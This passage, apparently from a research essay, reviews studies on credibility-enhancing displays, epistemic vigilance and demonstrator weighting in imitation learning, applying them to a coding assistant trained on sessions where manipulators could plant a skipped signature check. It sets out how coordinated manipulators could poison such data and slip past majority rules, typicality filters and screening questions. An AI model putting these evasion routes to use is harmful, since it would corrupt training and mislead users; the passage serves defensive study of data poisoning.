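Learners should therefore give more weight to a claim when the speaker does something that a disbeliever would avoid. Someone who says blue mushrooms are safe and eats a plateful deserves more trust than someone who says the same and declines to eat. The action doesn't have to be a sacrifice for a sincere speaker, since someone who rightly believes the mushrooms are safe loses nothing by eating them.

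### How much a display proves

The strength of this evidence is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the display if the speaker is sincere divided by its probability if the speaker is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of sincerity by this ratio. If a believer eats the mushroom with probability 0.9 and a disbeliever with probability 0.05, seeing the speaker eat it multiplies the odds by 18. A learner who began with even odds would then be about 95% sure that the speaker is sincere. A refusal would instead lower the learner's confidence to about 10%.

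Now suppose deceivers gain so much from being believed that they eat the mushroom with probability 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the same learner ends up only 60% sure. A stomach ache may deter someone who wants a few extra grey mushrooms, but not someone who sells blue ones to a whole town. Ten displays with a ratio of 1.5 would multiply the odds by about 58 if each were an independent decision. But a deceiver who found it worthwhile to eat one mushroom will probably eat the next, so repetition adds less evidence than that.

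A good display can make the majority rule reliable. In the earlier table, the majority of 11 was right only 25% of the time when half of all demonstrators were manipulators. Suppose the learner counts only demonstrators who have made a display, and that honest people are equally likely to make one whichever act they favour. With a ratio of 18, the majority of 11 is right about 97% of the time. With a ratio of 1.5, it is right about 45% of the time, which is still worse than chance.

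### How costly practices keep themselves going

Henrich also built a formal model of a belief and a practice that the belief justifies. *Explaining costly religious practices* (Brusse, Handfield and Zollman, 2022) describes the model's learners as more likely to adopt beliefs and practices that are common or that are held by people who seem successful. The learners find a belief more credible when the person who states it also acts on it. Once they hold the belief, the practice seems less burdensome to them than it is.

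For example, giving money to a church collection makes people poorer, so a learner who copies successful people should avoid it. But someone who gives willingly seems to sincerely believe that God rewards generosity. A learner who adopts this belief has a reason to give, and by giving persuades the next learner.

A simplified version, which is not Henrich's own set of equations, shows why this can go either way. Let b be the share of people who hold the belief and p the share who follow the practice. In each period,

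change in b = b(1 − b)(gp − s)

change in p = p(1 − p)(vb − c).

Here g is how much displays add to the belief's credibility, s is the strength of scepticism, v is how much the belief adds to the practice's appeal, and c is how much the practice's real burden takes away from that appeal. The practice spreads only when b is above c/v, and the belief spreads only when p is above s/g. With c = 0.1, v = 0.3, s = 0.05 and g = 0.2, these thresholds are a third and a quarter. If both shares start above their thresholds, everyone ends up believing and practising. If both start below, the belief and the practice die out. When c is greater than v, the practice can't take hold.

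Henrich's model has the same two outcomes and a tipping point between them, provided the practice isn't too burdensome. Its main result is that a burdensome practice can become self-sustaining even if it benefits nobody. Everyone in such a population bears the burden and is sincere.

### Sincere and wrong

The theory's main weakness as a defence is that a display is evidence of what the demonstrator believes, and that belief may be false. When a tenth of demonstrators were manipulators, a random copier got the good act 72% of the time. A perfect test of sincerity would raise that only to 80%, the rate among honest demonstrators.

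Many financial advisers earn commissions on the funds they sell, so critics suspect them of recommending expensive funds for their own benefit. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared Canadian advisers' personal investments with those of their clients. A 2018 draft, which covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients, reported that the advisers' own funds charged 2.43% a year on average and their clients' funds 2.36%. After fees, both groups trailed comparable market benchmarks by about 3% a year.

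Advisers probably didn't buy these funds just to persuade clients, because clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it, and advisers kept investing the same way after leaving the industry. A client who demanded to see the adviser's own portfolio would have found it convincing and still lost money.

Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that a firm could profit from bad advice by hiring advisers who sincerely believe in it, although the firms in their sample did not select advisers this way. A manipulator could similarly get bad demonstrations into training data by recruiting developers who honestly think signature checks are pointless, and those developers would pass any test of sincerity.

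Credibility-enhancing displays may help false beliefs in general to spread. *Exposure to Credibility-Enhancing Displays Predicts Adoption of Conspiracy Beliefs* (Grimes, 2023) surveyed 1,024 Americans and found that exposure to displays predicted conspiracy belief better than conservatism or a lack of reflection did. A survey can't show whether the exposure or the belief came first, since people who already hold such beliefs may seek out others who act on them.

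### The comparison with costly signalling

Henrich presented his theory as an alternative to costly signalling, an older idea from economics and biology. In a signalling model, a signal reliably identifies a trait that the receiver can't observe if it is worth sending only for senders who have the trait. For instance, finishing a difficult degree while working full time is easier for a diligent person, so it gives an employer better evidence of diligence than a promise to work hard.

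Brusse and colleagues argue that signalling theory and Henrich's theory explain different things and could both be true of the same ritual. An employer who sees the degree hires the applicant without needing to copy them. A learner who sees someone eat the mushroom adopts that person's belief about it and may eat one too. Signalling models predict who will send a signal and who will respond to it, with people's traits held fixed. Henrich's model predicts which beliefs will spread, assuming that learners trust people who act on their words.

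The second difference is a serious gap for a learner facing manipulators. Henrich's verbal argument is about deceivers, but nobody in his formal model chooses a display in order to deceive. According to signalling theory, a manipulator will make the display whenever G, the manipulator's gain from being believed, is greater than K, what a disbeliever loses by making the display.

Henrich objected that signalling requires a ritual to burden disbelievers much more than believers, whereas a day's fasting or a donation burdens both about equally. Brusse and colleagues reply that signalling also works if the benefits differ. Two people may make the same sacrifice to join a community, but only the one who plans to stay will find it worthwhile. A signal can also carry a penalty that honest people never suffer. For example, a gang tattoo does little harm to a loyal member but can be fatal to one who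 tries to join a rival gang.

Signals can also persist after they lose their meaning. If receivers deal only with people who send a signal, and the signal is easy enough for everyone to send, honest and dishonest people will both send it. Receivers then learn nothing from it, but they still won't deal with anyone who stops sending it.

There is more evidence that displays lead people to trust those who make them than that those who make them are trustworthy. Brusse and colleagues cite studies in which people responded favourably to religious signals, but only one of these also showed that those who sent the signal behaved better. In that study, members of religious kibbutzim who went to synagogue more often were more cooperative in a game played for money.

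### Tests with solar panels and scandals

The best field evidence on credibility-enhancing displays comes from a campaign to sell solar panels in 56 Connecticut towns between 2012 and 2015, which Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues analysed in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*. In each town, a volunteer ambassador encouraged residents to install panels through the campaign. About a third of the ambassadors installed panels through the campaign themselves, and they recruited 38% more residents than the others.

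More enthusiastic ambassadors might have been both more likely to buy panels and better at recruiting. To account for this, Kraft-Todd and colleagues used the fact that some ambassadors had roofs unsuitable for panels, which presumably has nothing to do with enthusiasm. Using roof suitability, they estimated that an ambassador's own installation led to about 27 extra installations per town, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 45. But this method can't separate the effect of residents seeing that the ambassador had installed panels from the effect of what the ambassador learned by going through an installation, which might have made them better at explaining it.

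Three online experiments avoided that problem by describing an ambassador to participants, who then rated how likely they were to install panels on a scale from one to seven. In the first, with 200 people, the average was 5.1 if the ambassador had installed panels and 4.0 if not. In the second, 399 people also read that they had overheard the ambassador's private opinion of solar power. The gap between installers and non-installers shrank to 0.4 points, while a favourable private opinion raised the average by 2.8. An ambassador who privately believed in panels but hadn't installed them was more persuasive (4.9) than one who had installed them without believing in them (2.5). In the third, with 1,206 people, the effect was smaller for four less common behaviours, including buying only used goods and replacing lawns.

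These results fit Henrich's claim that people use actions to infer beliefs. They also suggest a weakness in the defence, since a manipulator who can stage a private remark may be more persuasive than someone who makes a real display. The online participants only read a description of the ambassador's actions and reported what they intended to do, so the experiments don't show how well people detect a faked display.

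Evidence from religion is mostly correlational. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes a cross-cultural study in which parents' displays, such as attending services or keeping to a diet, predicted supernatural beliefs better than people's own thinking style did. Devout parents also influence their children in many other ways, although some surveys have adjusted for religious upbringing in general.

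*CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals* (Turpin, Andersen and Lanman, 2018) tested experimentally whether reading about a priest's actions changes religious belief. Each of 185 Irish Catholics read an article about a priest who died for others, a priest who committed sexual abuse without remorse, or cookery. Neither story about a priest had a significant effect on three questionnaires about religion or on a test of how quickly people associated religious words with "real" or "imaginary". Participants who remembered more religious displays by their parents were more religious on all three questionnaires.

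With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The participants had also remained Catholic through two decades of scandals, so one more article may have had little effect on their faith. Turpin and colleagues suggest that displays may matter while people are forming a belief but have little effect once it is established. They also mention a 2016 experiment on a new belief by Willard and others, in which people were more willing to bet on a surprising claim after an actor working for the researchers had behaved as if it were true. An AI system early in training has no long-held beliefs, so the experiments on new beliefs are probably the closer comparison.

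### What counts as a display in training data

Most of the text that language models learn from is speech in Henrich's sense. A forum post claiming that its author skipped checks for years without trouble is as easy to invent as the advice to skip them. A recorded session is better evidence because something happened on a real machine. Whether it counts as a display depends on how much someone who knew the act was bad would have lost by doing it.

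Skipping a check costs little. If one skipped check in 1,000 leads to a break-in and a break-in costs $10,000, the expected cost is $10. A manipulator can avoid even that by using a throwaway machine or installing a package they know nobody has tampered with. The potential gain is much larger than in a village, because an assistant that learns the habit may pass it on to all its users. If the manipulator gains one cent per user, 1,000 users are enough to cover the $10. Displays that would deter a deceptive forager may therefore do little to deter someone who wants to mislead an AI.

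Recordings are most informative when they show people acting for themselves with something to lose. The draft by Linnainmaa and colleagues cites research showing that estate agents keep their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more. Pharmacists and chefs are less likely than other shoppers to buy national brands when a cheaper store brand is available. In each case, experts' own choices reveal something that their advice to others might not. Engineers could likewise compare what a developer recommends in tutorials with what that developer does on a server that holds their customers' data. A developer who teaches others to skip the check but never skips it there is the kind of hypocrite that learners should be wary of, according to Henrich's theory.

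The comparison is possible only if the data link both acts to the same person. Anonymous data usually lack that link, and they also protect a contributor's reputation when an act later turns out badly. Keeping the link reduces privacy because it makes each person's records more revealing. Engineers could replace names with permanent code numbers, which would still link a person's sessions but wouldn't show whether the server was real or whether the person had anything at stake.

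Paying demonstrators by the item removes their stake more directly. A contractor who writes 50 model answers about installing packages earns the same whether the advice is good or bad, and never has to follow it. Most such contractors are presumably honest, but their answers are no evidence of sincerity, because someone who disbelieved the advice would write it just as readily (a likelihood ratio of one).

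Another difficulty is that people who know they are being recorded may behave well for show. *Virtue Discounting* reports that people are less likely to credit a good act to principle when others could see it. Engineers could similarly give less weight to sessions that contributors made knowing an AI would learn from them, and more weight to habits that contributors had already shown in their ordinary work.

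Engineers could also give contributors a stake by requiring a deposit, which they would lose if someone traced a break-in to the act they had shown. If the chance of tracing it is one in 100 and a manipulator expects to gain $50 from a session, the deposit must exceed $5,000 to deter them. An honest developer who shows the bad act a fifth of the time would expect to lose about $10 per session, and few would risk $5,000 to contribute a session.

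## How can a learner work out whom to trust?

A designer could build a fixed rule into a learner to trust any of the cues described so far, whether majorities, high payoffs, large followings or displays of sincerity. But the learner would keep following the cue even when a manipulator fakes it. A learner can instead work out whom to trust from experience, by comparing what demonstrators show or claim with what turns out to be true and adjusting how much it relies on each person or kind of cue.

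### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental abilities for judging both the source and the content of a message before accepting it. A listener normally wants a message to be true, while a speaker wants it to have a certain effect, whether or not it is true. If listeners believed everything, speakers would often do better by misleading them, and listening would stop being worthwhile. Since people rely heavily on what others tell them, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners are vigilant enough to keep most communication honest. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to collide with them but also watch where the strangers are going, mostly without realizing it.

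A reliable source must be competent, which means having the right information, and benevolent, which means wanting to share it. Both depend on the subject and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a woman who is generally reliable about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Studying a speaker's manner helps little, because even trained observers find it hard to detect lies from behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds.

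Vigilance towards content means checking whether a message fits what the listener already believes. Suppose someone who thinks Gil is a doctor hears from a friend that Gil is 22. Almost nobody qualifies that young, so the listener must give up either the belief about Gil's job or some confidence in the friend. This check works only if the listener already knows something that conflicts with the message. A coding assistant that has never encountered a tampered package will not detect anything unusual in a session where a developer skips the signature check.

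### Inferring knowledge and helpfulness together

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, turned vigilance towards the source into a calculation. They modelled children who learn the names of objects from an informant. Let s be the correct name, ℓ the name the informant gives, k whether the informant is knowledgeable and h whether the informant is helpful. By Bayes' rule,

P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) P(s) P(k) P(h).

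The left side is what the learner should believe about all three unknowns after hearing the name. The right side multiplies what the learner believed beforehand by the chance that such an informant would give that name. If the learner already knows s, it can infer something about k and h from the answer and use that to judge what the informant says about unfamiliar objects.

Suppose there are four possible names, and the learner starts out 60% confident that the informant is knowledgeable and 60% confident that the informant is helpful. These starting values best matched the choices of four-year-olds. In *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) make the simplifying assumptions that knowledgeable informants know the right name, ignorant ones guess, helpful ones give the name they believe, and unhelpful ones give a different name. If the informant's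 type stays the same, answers to questions the learner can check change its beliefs as follows.

| Type of informant | At the start | One right answer | Three right answers | One wrong answer | Three wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 36% | 78% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Knowledgeable and unhelpful | 24% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 59% |
| Ignorant | 40% | 22% | 2% | 56% | 41% |

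Three right answers nearly settle the matter, but after three wrong ones the learner still can't tell a deceiver from someone who is guessing.

The model also explains why agreement can be persuasive. Three ignorant informants who guess independently among four names all agree only one time in 16, so agreement suggests knowledge. Shafto and colleagues note that this inference fails if informants collude. In the model, deceivers don't care which wrong name the learner adopts, so they seldom agree with one another. But manipulators who all want the assistant to skip the signature check will agree every time, and the model's learner would take their agreement as a sign of knowledge.

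### When a lie is as useful as the truth

If there are only two options and a knowledgeable liar always recommends the wrong one, the learner can simply do the opposite. More generally, a source that is right with probability a multiplies the odds of the option it recommends by

a/(1 − a).

When there are two options, advice from a source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of the recommended option by four. Advice from a source that is right 20% of the time divides those odds by four, which is equally informative if the learner reverses it. A source that is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged, so a liar can make its advice useless by mixing in enough truth. Lies are also less informative when there are more options. With four options, a source known to always lie rules out only one, and a learner who picks at random among the other three is right a third of the time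 instead of a quarter.

Reversal also requires the liar to be predictable. Shafto and colleagues modelled an informant who always lies, but they acknowledge that real deceivers sometimes tell the truth to deceive. A manipulator can even mislead without saying anything false. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, gives the example of a researcher funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

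Adults find it hard to learn from people who mislead without lying. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues. Some clue-givers were helpful, some chose clues at random, and others tried to mislead but could not lie. People learned efficiently from the helpful clue-givers. They usually recognised the unhelpful ones, but had trouble working out how the clues were misleading and what to conclude from them. They also tended to assume that a clue-giver meant to help, and explicit feedback only partly corrected this. A learner that detects a manipulator but can't identify the manipulator's strategy is safer ignoring the advice than reversing it.

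### Who gains if the learner agrees?

One clue to a source's helpfulness is what it gains from the learner's choice. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, modelled how a listener should take this into account, and *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports two experiments. In the later version of the model, a speaker tries to bring about the action with the highest value of

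λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S,

where R_L is the listener's reward, R_S is the speaker's reward, and λ measures benevolence, from zero for pure selfishness to one for pure altruism. The listener works backwards from the recommendation to the rewards that would explain it.

For example, suppose a credit card is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse for the listener than the alternative. The speaker recommends it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3J)), where J is the change in the speaker's weighted total if the listener takes the card. If λ is 0.5 and the speaker earns no commission, a recommendation raises the chance that the card is good from 50% to 82%. With a commission worth one unit, a recommendation raises that chance to only 66%, because the speaker would recommend a bad card half the time. If λ is 0.9, the same commission lowers the chance only from 94% to 92%.

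In the first experiment, 626 Americans read about advice on credit cards, houses and medicines. The person recommending a card, for instance, was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to earn between nothing and $1,000. Participants trusted advice less when the adviser gained more from it, but the gain mattered less when they thought the adviser cared about them. The model's average predictions closely matched participants' judgements, but so did a much simpler rule that subtracts the adviser's incentive from the adviser's benevolence.

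A second experiment with 555 people distinguished between the two explanations by making payoffs shared, for instance by splitting the card's bonus between adviser and customer. Larger incentives now increased trust, as the model predicted and the simple rule did not. The researchers had excluded 83 people who did not understand that the payoffs were shared, so the result shows what people do once they understand the incentives. The coding assistant would find the incentives harder to understand, because a manipulator who plans to distribute tampered packages will not say so.

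### Learning which cues to follow

A learner can also adjust its trust without any theory of what others know or want. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose that people learn whom to copy by the same process through which they learn what tastes good. Suppose someone is deciding whether to hunt rabbit. The option has features, such as the size of the rabbit and the share of other people who hunt rabbits. The learner estimates its value as

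Q = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the values of the two features, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights the learner gives them. When the choice brings a reward R, each weight changes by

α(R − Q)s,

where s is the value of that feature and α is the learning rate. Weights rise when the outcome is better than expected and fall when it is worse. If other people's choices have predicted reward, their weight becomes positive and the learner tends to copy the majority. If other people's payoffs have predicted it, the learner comes to copy the successful.

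Schultner and colleagues tested this in six online experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, 285 participants chose 50 times between two colours, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%. They also saw computer-generated choices presented as those of 100 earlier participants. Most of these choices favoured the better colour in one group and the worse colour in the other. Everyone then chose between two new colours that were equally good. On the first of these choices, 92% of the group with helpful majorities followed the majority, compared with 30% of the other group.

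The second experiment showed participants other people's payoffs instead of their choices and produced the same pattern. The third showed both choices and payoffs, but only one of them predicted reward, and participants later favoured whichever one had. With four options, 73% of people who had seen helpful majorities chose the majority's option, compared with 14% of those who had seen misleading ones. The effect carried over to a different task, in which people estimated the number of items on a screen and could revise their answer after seeing someone else's. People who had seen helpful majorities were 29% more open to influence.

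The sixth experiment tested whether people learn about social and non-social features in the same way. When other people's choices also predicted reward, participants learned less about the colours, as expected if the two kinds of feature compete for credit for the same outcome. Across all six experiments, this model explained people's choices better than one with fixed rules.

Schultner and colleagues also simulated learners who began with no preference for any social cue. In a fast-changing environment, the learners gave less weight to other people's choices and more weight to the payoffs those people received, which is broadly consistent with the evolutionary models of McElreath and colleagues. They copied others' choices more when some options could kill them. Individuals in the same environment still ended up with different strategies, because some happened to be luckier when they followed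 the crowd.

### When a cue stops predicting reward

A learner of this kind can recover from misplaced trust. Suppose its learning rate is 0.1, 80% of demonstrators choose the same option, and no other feature matters. If following them stops bringing any reward, each failure reduces the weight on their choices by 6.4%, so about ten failures halve it. Schultner and colleagues' model predicts that the weight falls to zero if the cue no longer predicts reward, and that if the cue predicts the wrong option, the weight turns negative and the learner copies the minority.

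This protects the learner only if its rewards reflect the harm. If one skipped signature check in 1,000 leads to a break-in, as in the earlier examples, the assistant would get 999 small reasons to trust whoever skipped the check for every reason not to. Schultner and colleagues gave feedback immediately after each choice in their experiments, but they suggest ways to extend the model to delayed rewards.

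A manipulator could also exploit the way people carry lessons over to new choices. In the first experiment, most people who had learned to distrust majorities also went against them on the new colours, although this gave them no advantage. A manipulator could try to make honest majorities fail on trivial choices, and then present the bad act as the minority's choice on an important one.

People may also be slow to unlearn what someone has told them about a demonstrator. In *Effects of described demonstrator ability on brain and behavior*, Selbing, Becker and colleagues (2025) had 45 people learn to avoid electric shocks by making choices and watching demonstrators. The researchers described some demonstrators as the best and others as the worst, but all chose at random. Participants performed equally well with both, whereas an earlier study by the same group had found that people learned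 better from demonstrators with flattering descriptions.

However, a follow-up analysis found that participants were more likely to make the same choice as a demonstrator described as one of the best, although copying never helped. Selbing and colleagues found no sign that this tendency faded over the experiment, but with so few participants, they could have missed a gradual change. Only about half of the participants seemed to copy at all. A false description may therefore lead people to copy a demonstrator without making their own overall performance worse.

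A learner can limit the damage from bad advice by keeping untested advice separate from its general beliefs. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) compares simulated mushroom foragers that copied another agent's action with foragers that updated their beliefs on another agent's opinion. Copying a wrong action affected only one choice, while adopting a wrong opinion also distorted later choices. In simple environments, foragers that could perceive few features of each mushroom did worse by learning from others' opinions than by ignoring them.

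### Asking why someone acted

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) criticise both fixed rules and reward learning in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* for treating other people's behaviour as a signal to weight and ignoring the goals and beliefs behind it. For example, a crowd heading for a famous Italian restaurant is a poor guide for someone who wants Asian food, even if the crowd has been reliable in the past.

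Ying and colleagues designed a game in which players looked for a treasure chest on a grid. A coloured barrier might block the way, and only one of several wizards had the amulet needed to pass it. On each turn, a player could either move or watch another character take a step. The characters usually knew which wizard had the amulet but might be after a different chest. Their model inferred each character's goal and watched only when the expected information was worth the delay. In four experiments, its predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.90 or above with their actual behaviour. Versions that ignored the characters' goals or the delay did worse.

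This approach could help an assistant recognise unrepresentative demonstrators, such as the developer whose company has already verified every package. The characters in the game never tried to mislead anyone, so the results don't show whether people can infer a goal that someone is hiding.

### What young children can and can't do

Children begin to judge sources early. Sperber and colleagues cite evidence that 16-month-old infants notice when someone misuses a familiar word. In a common test for preschoolers, one adult names familiar objects correctly, another names them wrongly, and the child then chooses which adult to ask about a new object. Four-year-olds usually choose the accurate one. Their preference weakens when the difference is smaller, such as when one adult is right 75% of the time and the other 25%. They prefer their own teacher to a stranger at first, but switch if the teacher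 names three familiar objects wrongly and the stranger names them correctly. *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust* (Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) argues that such choices rest on an understanding of how knowledge leads to action.

Young children find deception harder to handle. In a 2009 experiment by Mascaro and Sperber, a puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet. At first, four-year-olds always followed the puppet. After the experimenter warned them that it was a big liar, they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. Three-year-olds kept trusting it. In another study that Eaves and Shafto describe, an adult pointed to the empty cup ten times in a row and fooled three-year-olds repeatedly.

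Shafto and colleagues suggest that younger children expect people to be helpful and need more evidence to abandon that expectation. Their model best matched three-year-olds when it started with a belief about as strong as if the child had already seen three acts, 2.7 of them helpful. After three clear deceptions, the expected share of helpful acts would fall to 2.7 out of six, or 45%, so this belief alone doesn't explain why an adult could fool children ten times. Children may also find it hard to ignore an adult's pointing, since they did better when the adult marked a cup with an object instead. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have understood the word "liar".

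Older preschoolers are fallible too. Eaves and Shafto cite studies in which children favoured informants who were attractive, had a familiar accent or were the same sex as the child. In another study, preschoolers more often accepted information from a nice person without expertise than from a mean expert. A manipulator can easily be nice, though preferring the nice person would make sense if meanness were a sign of deceit.

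### Are people gullible?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued in the 1990s that people automatically believe what they hear and reject it only afterwards, if they make the effort. In one experiment, participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal showing whether it was true. When something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true.

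*Epistemic Vigilance* replies that participants had no reason to care whether a Monishna was a star. In a 2005 experiment, Hasson and others used statements whose falsehood would be informative, such as "Patrick is a good father", and automatic belief disappeared. The paper adds that people who trusted by default would still need some form of vigilance to recognise when to be suspicious. Mercier and Sperber have also argued that reasoning evolved largely for communication. It lets speakers offer arguments to doubtful listeners, who can judge the arguments without having to trust the speaker.

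Other research suggests that people are not generally gullible. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) argues that people waste much of the valuable information they could get from others. One possible reason is that they suspect dishonesty. *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* (Watson and Morgan, 2024) found that competition encouraged dishonest advice and made people rely less on social information.

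But someone who ignores good advice is not necessarily good at spotting bad advice. Participants in the rectangle game usually recognised misleading providers but still struggled to interpret the clues those providers gave, and some people in Asch's experiments went along with the actors' wrong answers. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a community that does not welcome dissenters and whose members seem to have abandoned their usual caution. The evidence suggests people have useful defences but apply them unevenly, so an AI that imitates people's habits of trust would acquire their lapses too. Researchers have started to test language models for vigilance directly, as in *Under the Influence* (2026).

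### How many checks does it take?

An engineer can test demonstrators on questions whose answers are known. Suppose honest demonstrators answer correctly 80% of the time and manipulators 20%. A correct answer is then four times as likely to come from an honest demonstrator, so it multiplies the odds of honesty by four, while a wrong answer divides them by four. Three correct answers turn even odds into 64 to 1, or about a 98.5% chance that the demonstrator is honest. If a tenth of demonstrators are manipulators, the odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to 576 to 1.

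Requiring a perfect score on three questions would reject 49% of honest demonstrators. Asking seven questions and requiring at least five correct answers would accept 85% of honest demonstrators and about 0.5% of manipulators.

For the coding assistant, the engineers could mix tampered packages into ordinary tasks to test contributors as well as acts. Anyone who installs one without checking its signature fails that test. This also makes fake accounts more work to run, since each has to supply several good demonstrations before the assistant trusts it.

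This test works only if manipulators do badly on the questions. If they get 70% right, a correct answer multiplies the odds of honesty by only 8/7. An honest demonstrator would then need about 160 questions on average to reach odds of 64 to 1, compared with about five when manipulators get 20% right. Passing the test is no evidence of honesty if manipulators can recognise the questions and answer them as honest people would, or if they behave well until an important choice arises. The questions must therefore look like ordinary work and cover the acts that a manipulator would want to corrupt, because a developer's perfect record on passwords and backups is little evidence of whether they check signatures.

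## How do imitation-learning algorithms weight demonstrators of unknown quality?

Engineers often have recordings from many people but no test results showing who is skilled. Behaviour cloning gives every recorded action the same weight. Newer algorithms estimate each demonstrator's skill from the recordings, which works well when bad demonstrators act roughly at random. Demonstrators who are consistently wrong are harder to detect, because when two groups each behave consistently, it is impossible to tell from the recordings alone which group is right.

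### Temperature as conformity

A trained clone gives each possible action a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how the system turns those probabilities into choices. At temperature τ, it chooses action i with probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ),

where pᵢ is the model's original probability for that action and the sum runs over all actions. A temperature of 1 gives unbiased copying, and lower temperatures give an increasingly strong conformist bias. Suppose a fifth of developers always skip the signature check and the rest check 80% of the time, so that 64% of sessions show the check. The coding assistant then checks about 76% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and about 95% of the time at 0.2. If half of the developers are manipulators, only 40% of sessions show the check, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers that to 31%.

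The exponent 1/τ works the same way as the exponent Toyokawa and colleagues used to measure conformity in people. Their average exponents of 1.65 and 3.0 correspond to temperatures (τ) of about 0.61 and 0.33.

As with the majority rule, the effect of temperature depends on whether the model counts different ways of checking as one action. For example, 60% of developers might check, using four equally common commands, while 40% skip the check with a single command. If the model treats each command as a separate action, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the chance of checking from 60% to 36%.

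### When a copy beats its demonstrators

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Transcendence* (2024) that lowering an imitator's sampling temperature can make it better than everyone it learned from. In their mathematical model, a randomly chosen demonstrator acts in each situation. An imitator at temperature 1 therefore gets the average of the demonstrators' scores, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's score. At a low temperature, it chooses the demonstrators' most common action and avoids mistakes that only a few of them make.

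They tested this by training chess models on lichess.org games by players below a certain rating. The models learned only from the text of the moves and the results, without being given the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, so the gain probably came largely from avoiding occasional blunders.

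A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves were less varied. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player differs from a 2,000-rated player in more than random mistakes. If better players share their remaining weaknesses, a majority vote won't remove those weaknesses.

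Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, fine-tuned a small language model on paragraphs written by simulated experts about fictional people and places. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts but made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The right answer was usually the most common one because the wrong answers were scattered. Coordinated manipulators could exploit this by all giving the same wrong answer. If everyone else's mistakes stay scattered, that answer becomes the most common once the manipulators make up more than a sixth of the experts.

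When experts share misconceptions, lowering the temperature doesn't help, but the model can still be accurate if people write mostly about what they know. In simulations with enough experts and a strong enough tendency to do this, accuracy was nearly perfect, although each expert knew at most a tenth of the facts. In effect, the model gave the most weight to whoever wrote most about a subject, so a manipulator could gain influence by contributing many sessions about one rarely used package.

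Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Training a model towards its own most common answer can make such a mistake permanent. An analysis in *SIMIT* (2026) found that a wrong answer with a starting probability of 75% has at least a 98% chance of still being the most common after ten rounds of training with 32 sampled answers each. This applies to a model that trains on one question in isolation. Training on many questions together can do better, because skills learned on one may help with another.

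### Weighting individual recordings

Engineers can change the data instead of the temperature. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that removing the worst demonstrations from RoboMimic, a collection of robot demonstrations by people of different skill, can significantly improve the result. But the worst demonstrations are hard to identify without a reliable measure of quality.

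*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) uses typicality as a substitute for quality. Its method ranks samples by how much they differ from their neighbours, treats the most typical ones as clean, and learns from them how to restore noisy data. On a simulated picking task, success rose from 54% to 91% as the share treated as clean fell from 90% to 50%, but dropped to 3% when that share was 30%. The method assumes that at least half of the data is clean, so it has much the same weakness as the majority rule.

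Other weightings resemble payoff bias. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) estimates the value of each part of a robot demonstration, using retries as evidence, and gives less weight to the parts where the operator made a mistake. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) deals with demonstrators who are unrepresentative because their bodies differ from the robot's. The robot learns from experience which movements its body can't perform and gives less weight to demonstrations that contain them. Both methods would probably miss a skipped signature check, since skipping it is easy and rarely leads to a retry.

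### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If the data show who made each recording, an algorithm can look for patterns in the whole of a person's work. Statisticians have estimated the error rates of individual judges in this way since the 1970s. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, applied the idea to imitation with an algorithm called ILEED. It assumes that a demonstrator with expertise ρ takes action a with probability

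ρπ(a) + (1 − ρ)/A,

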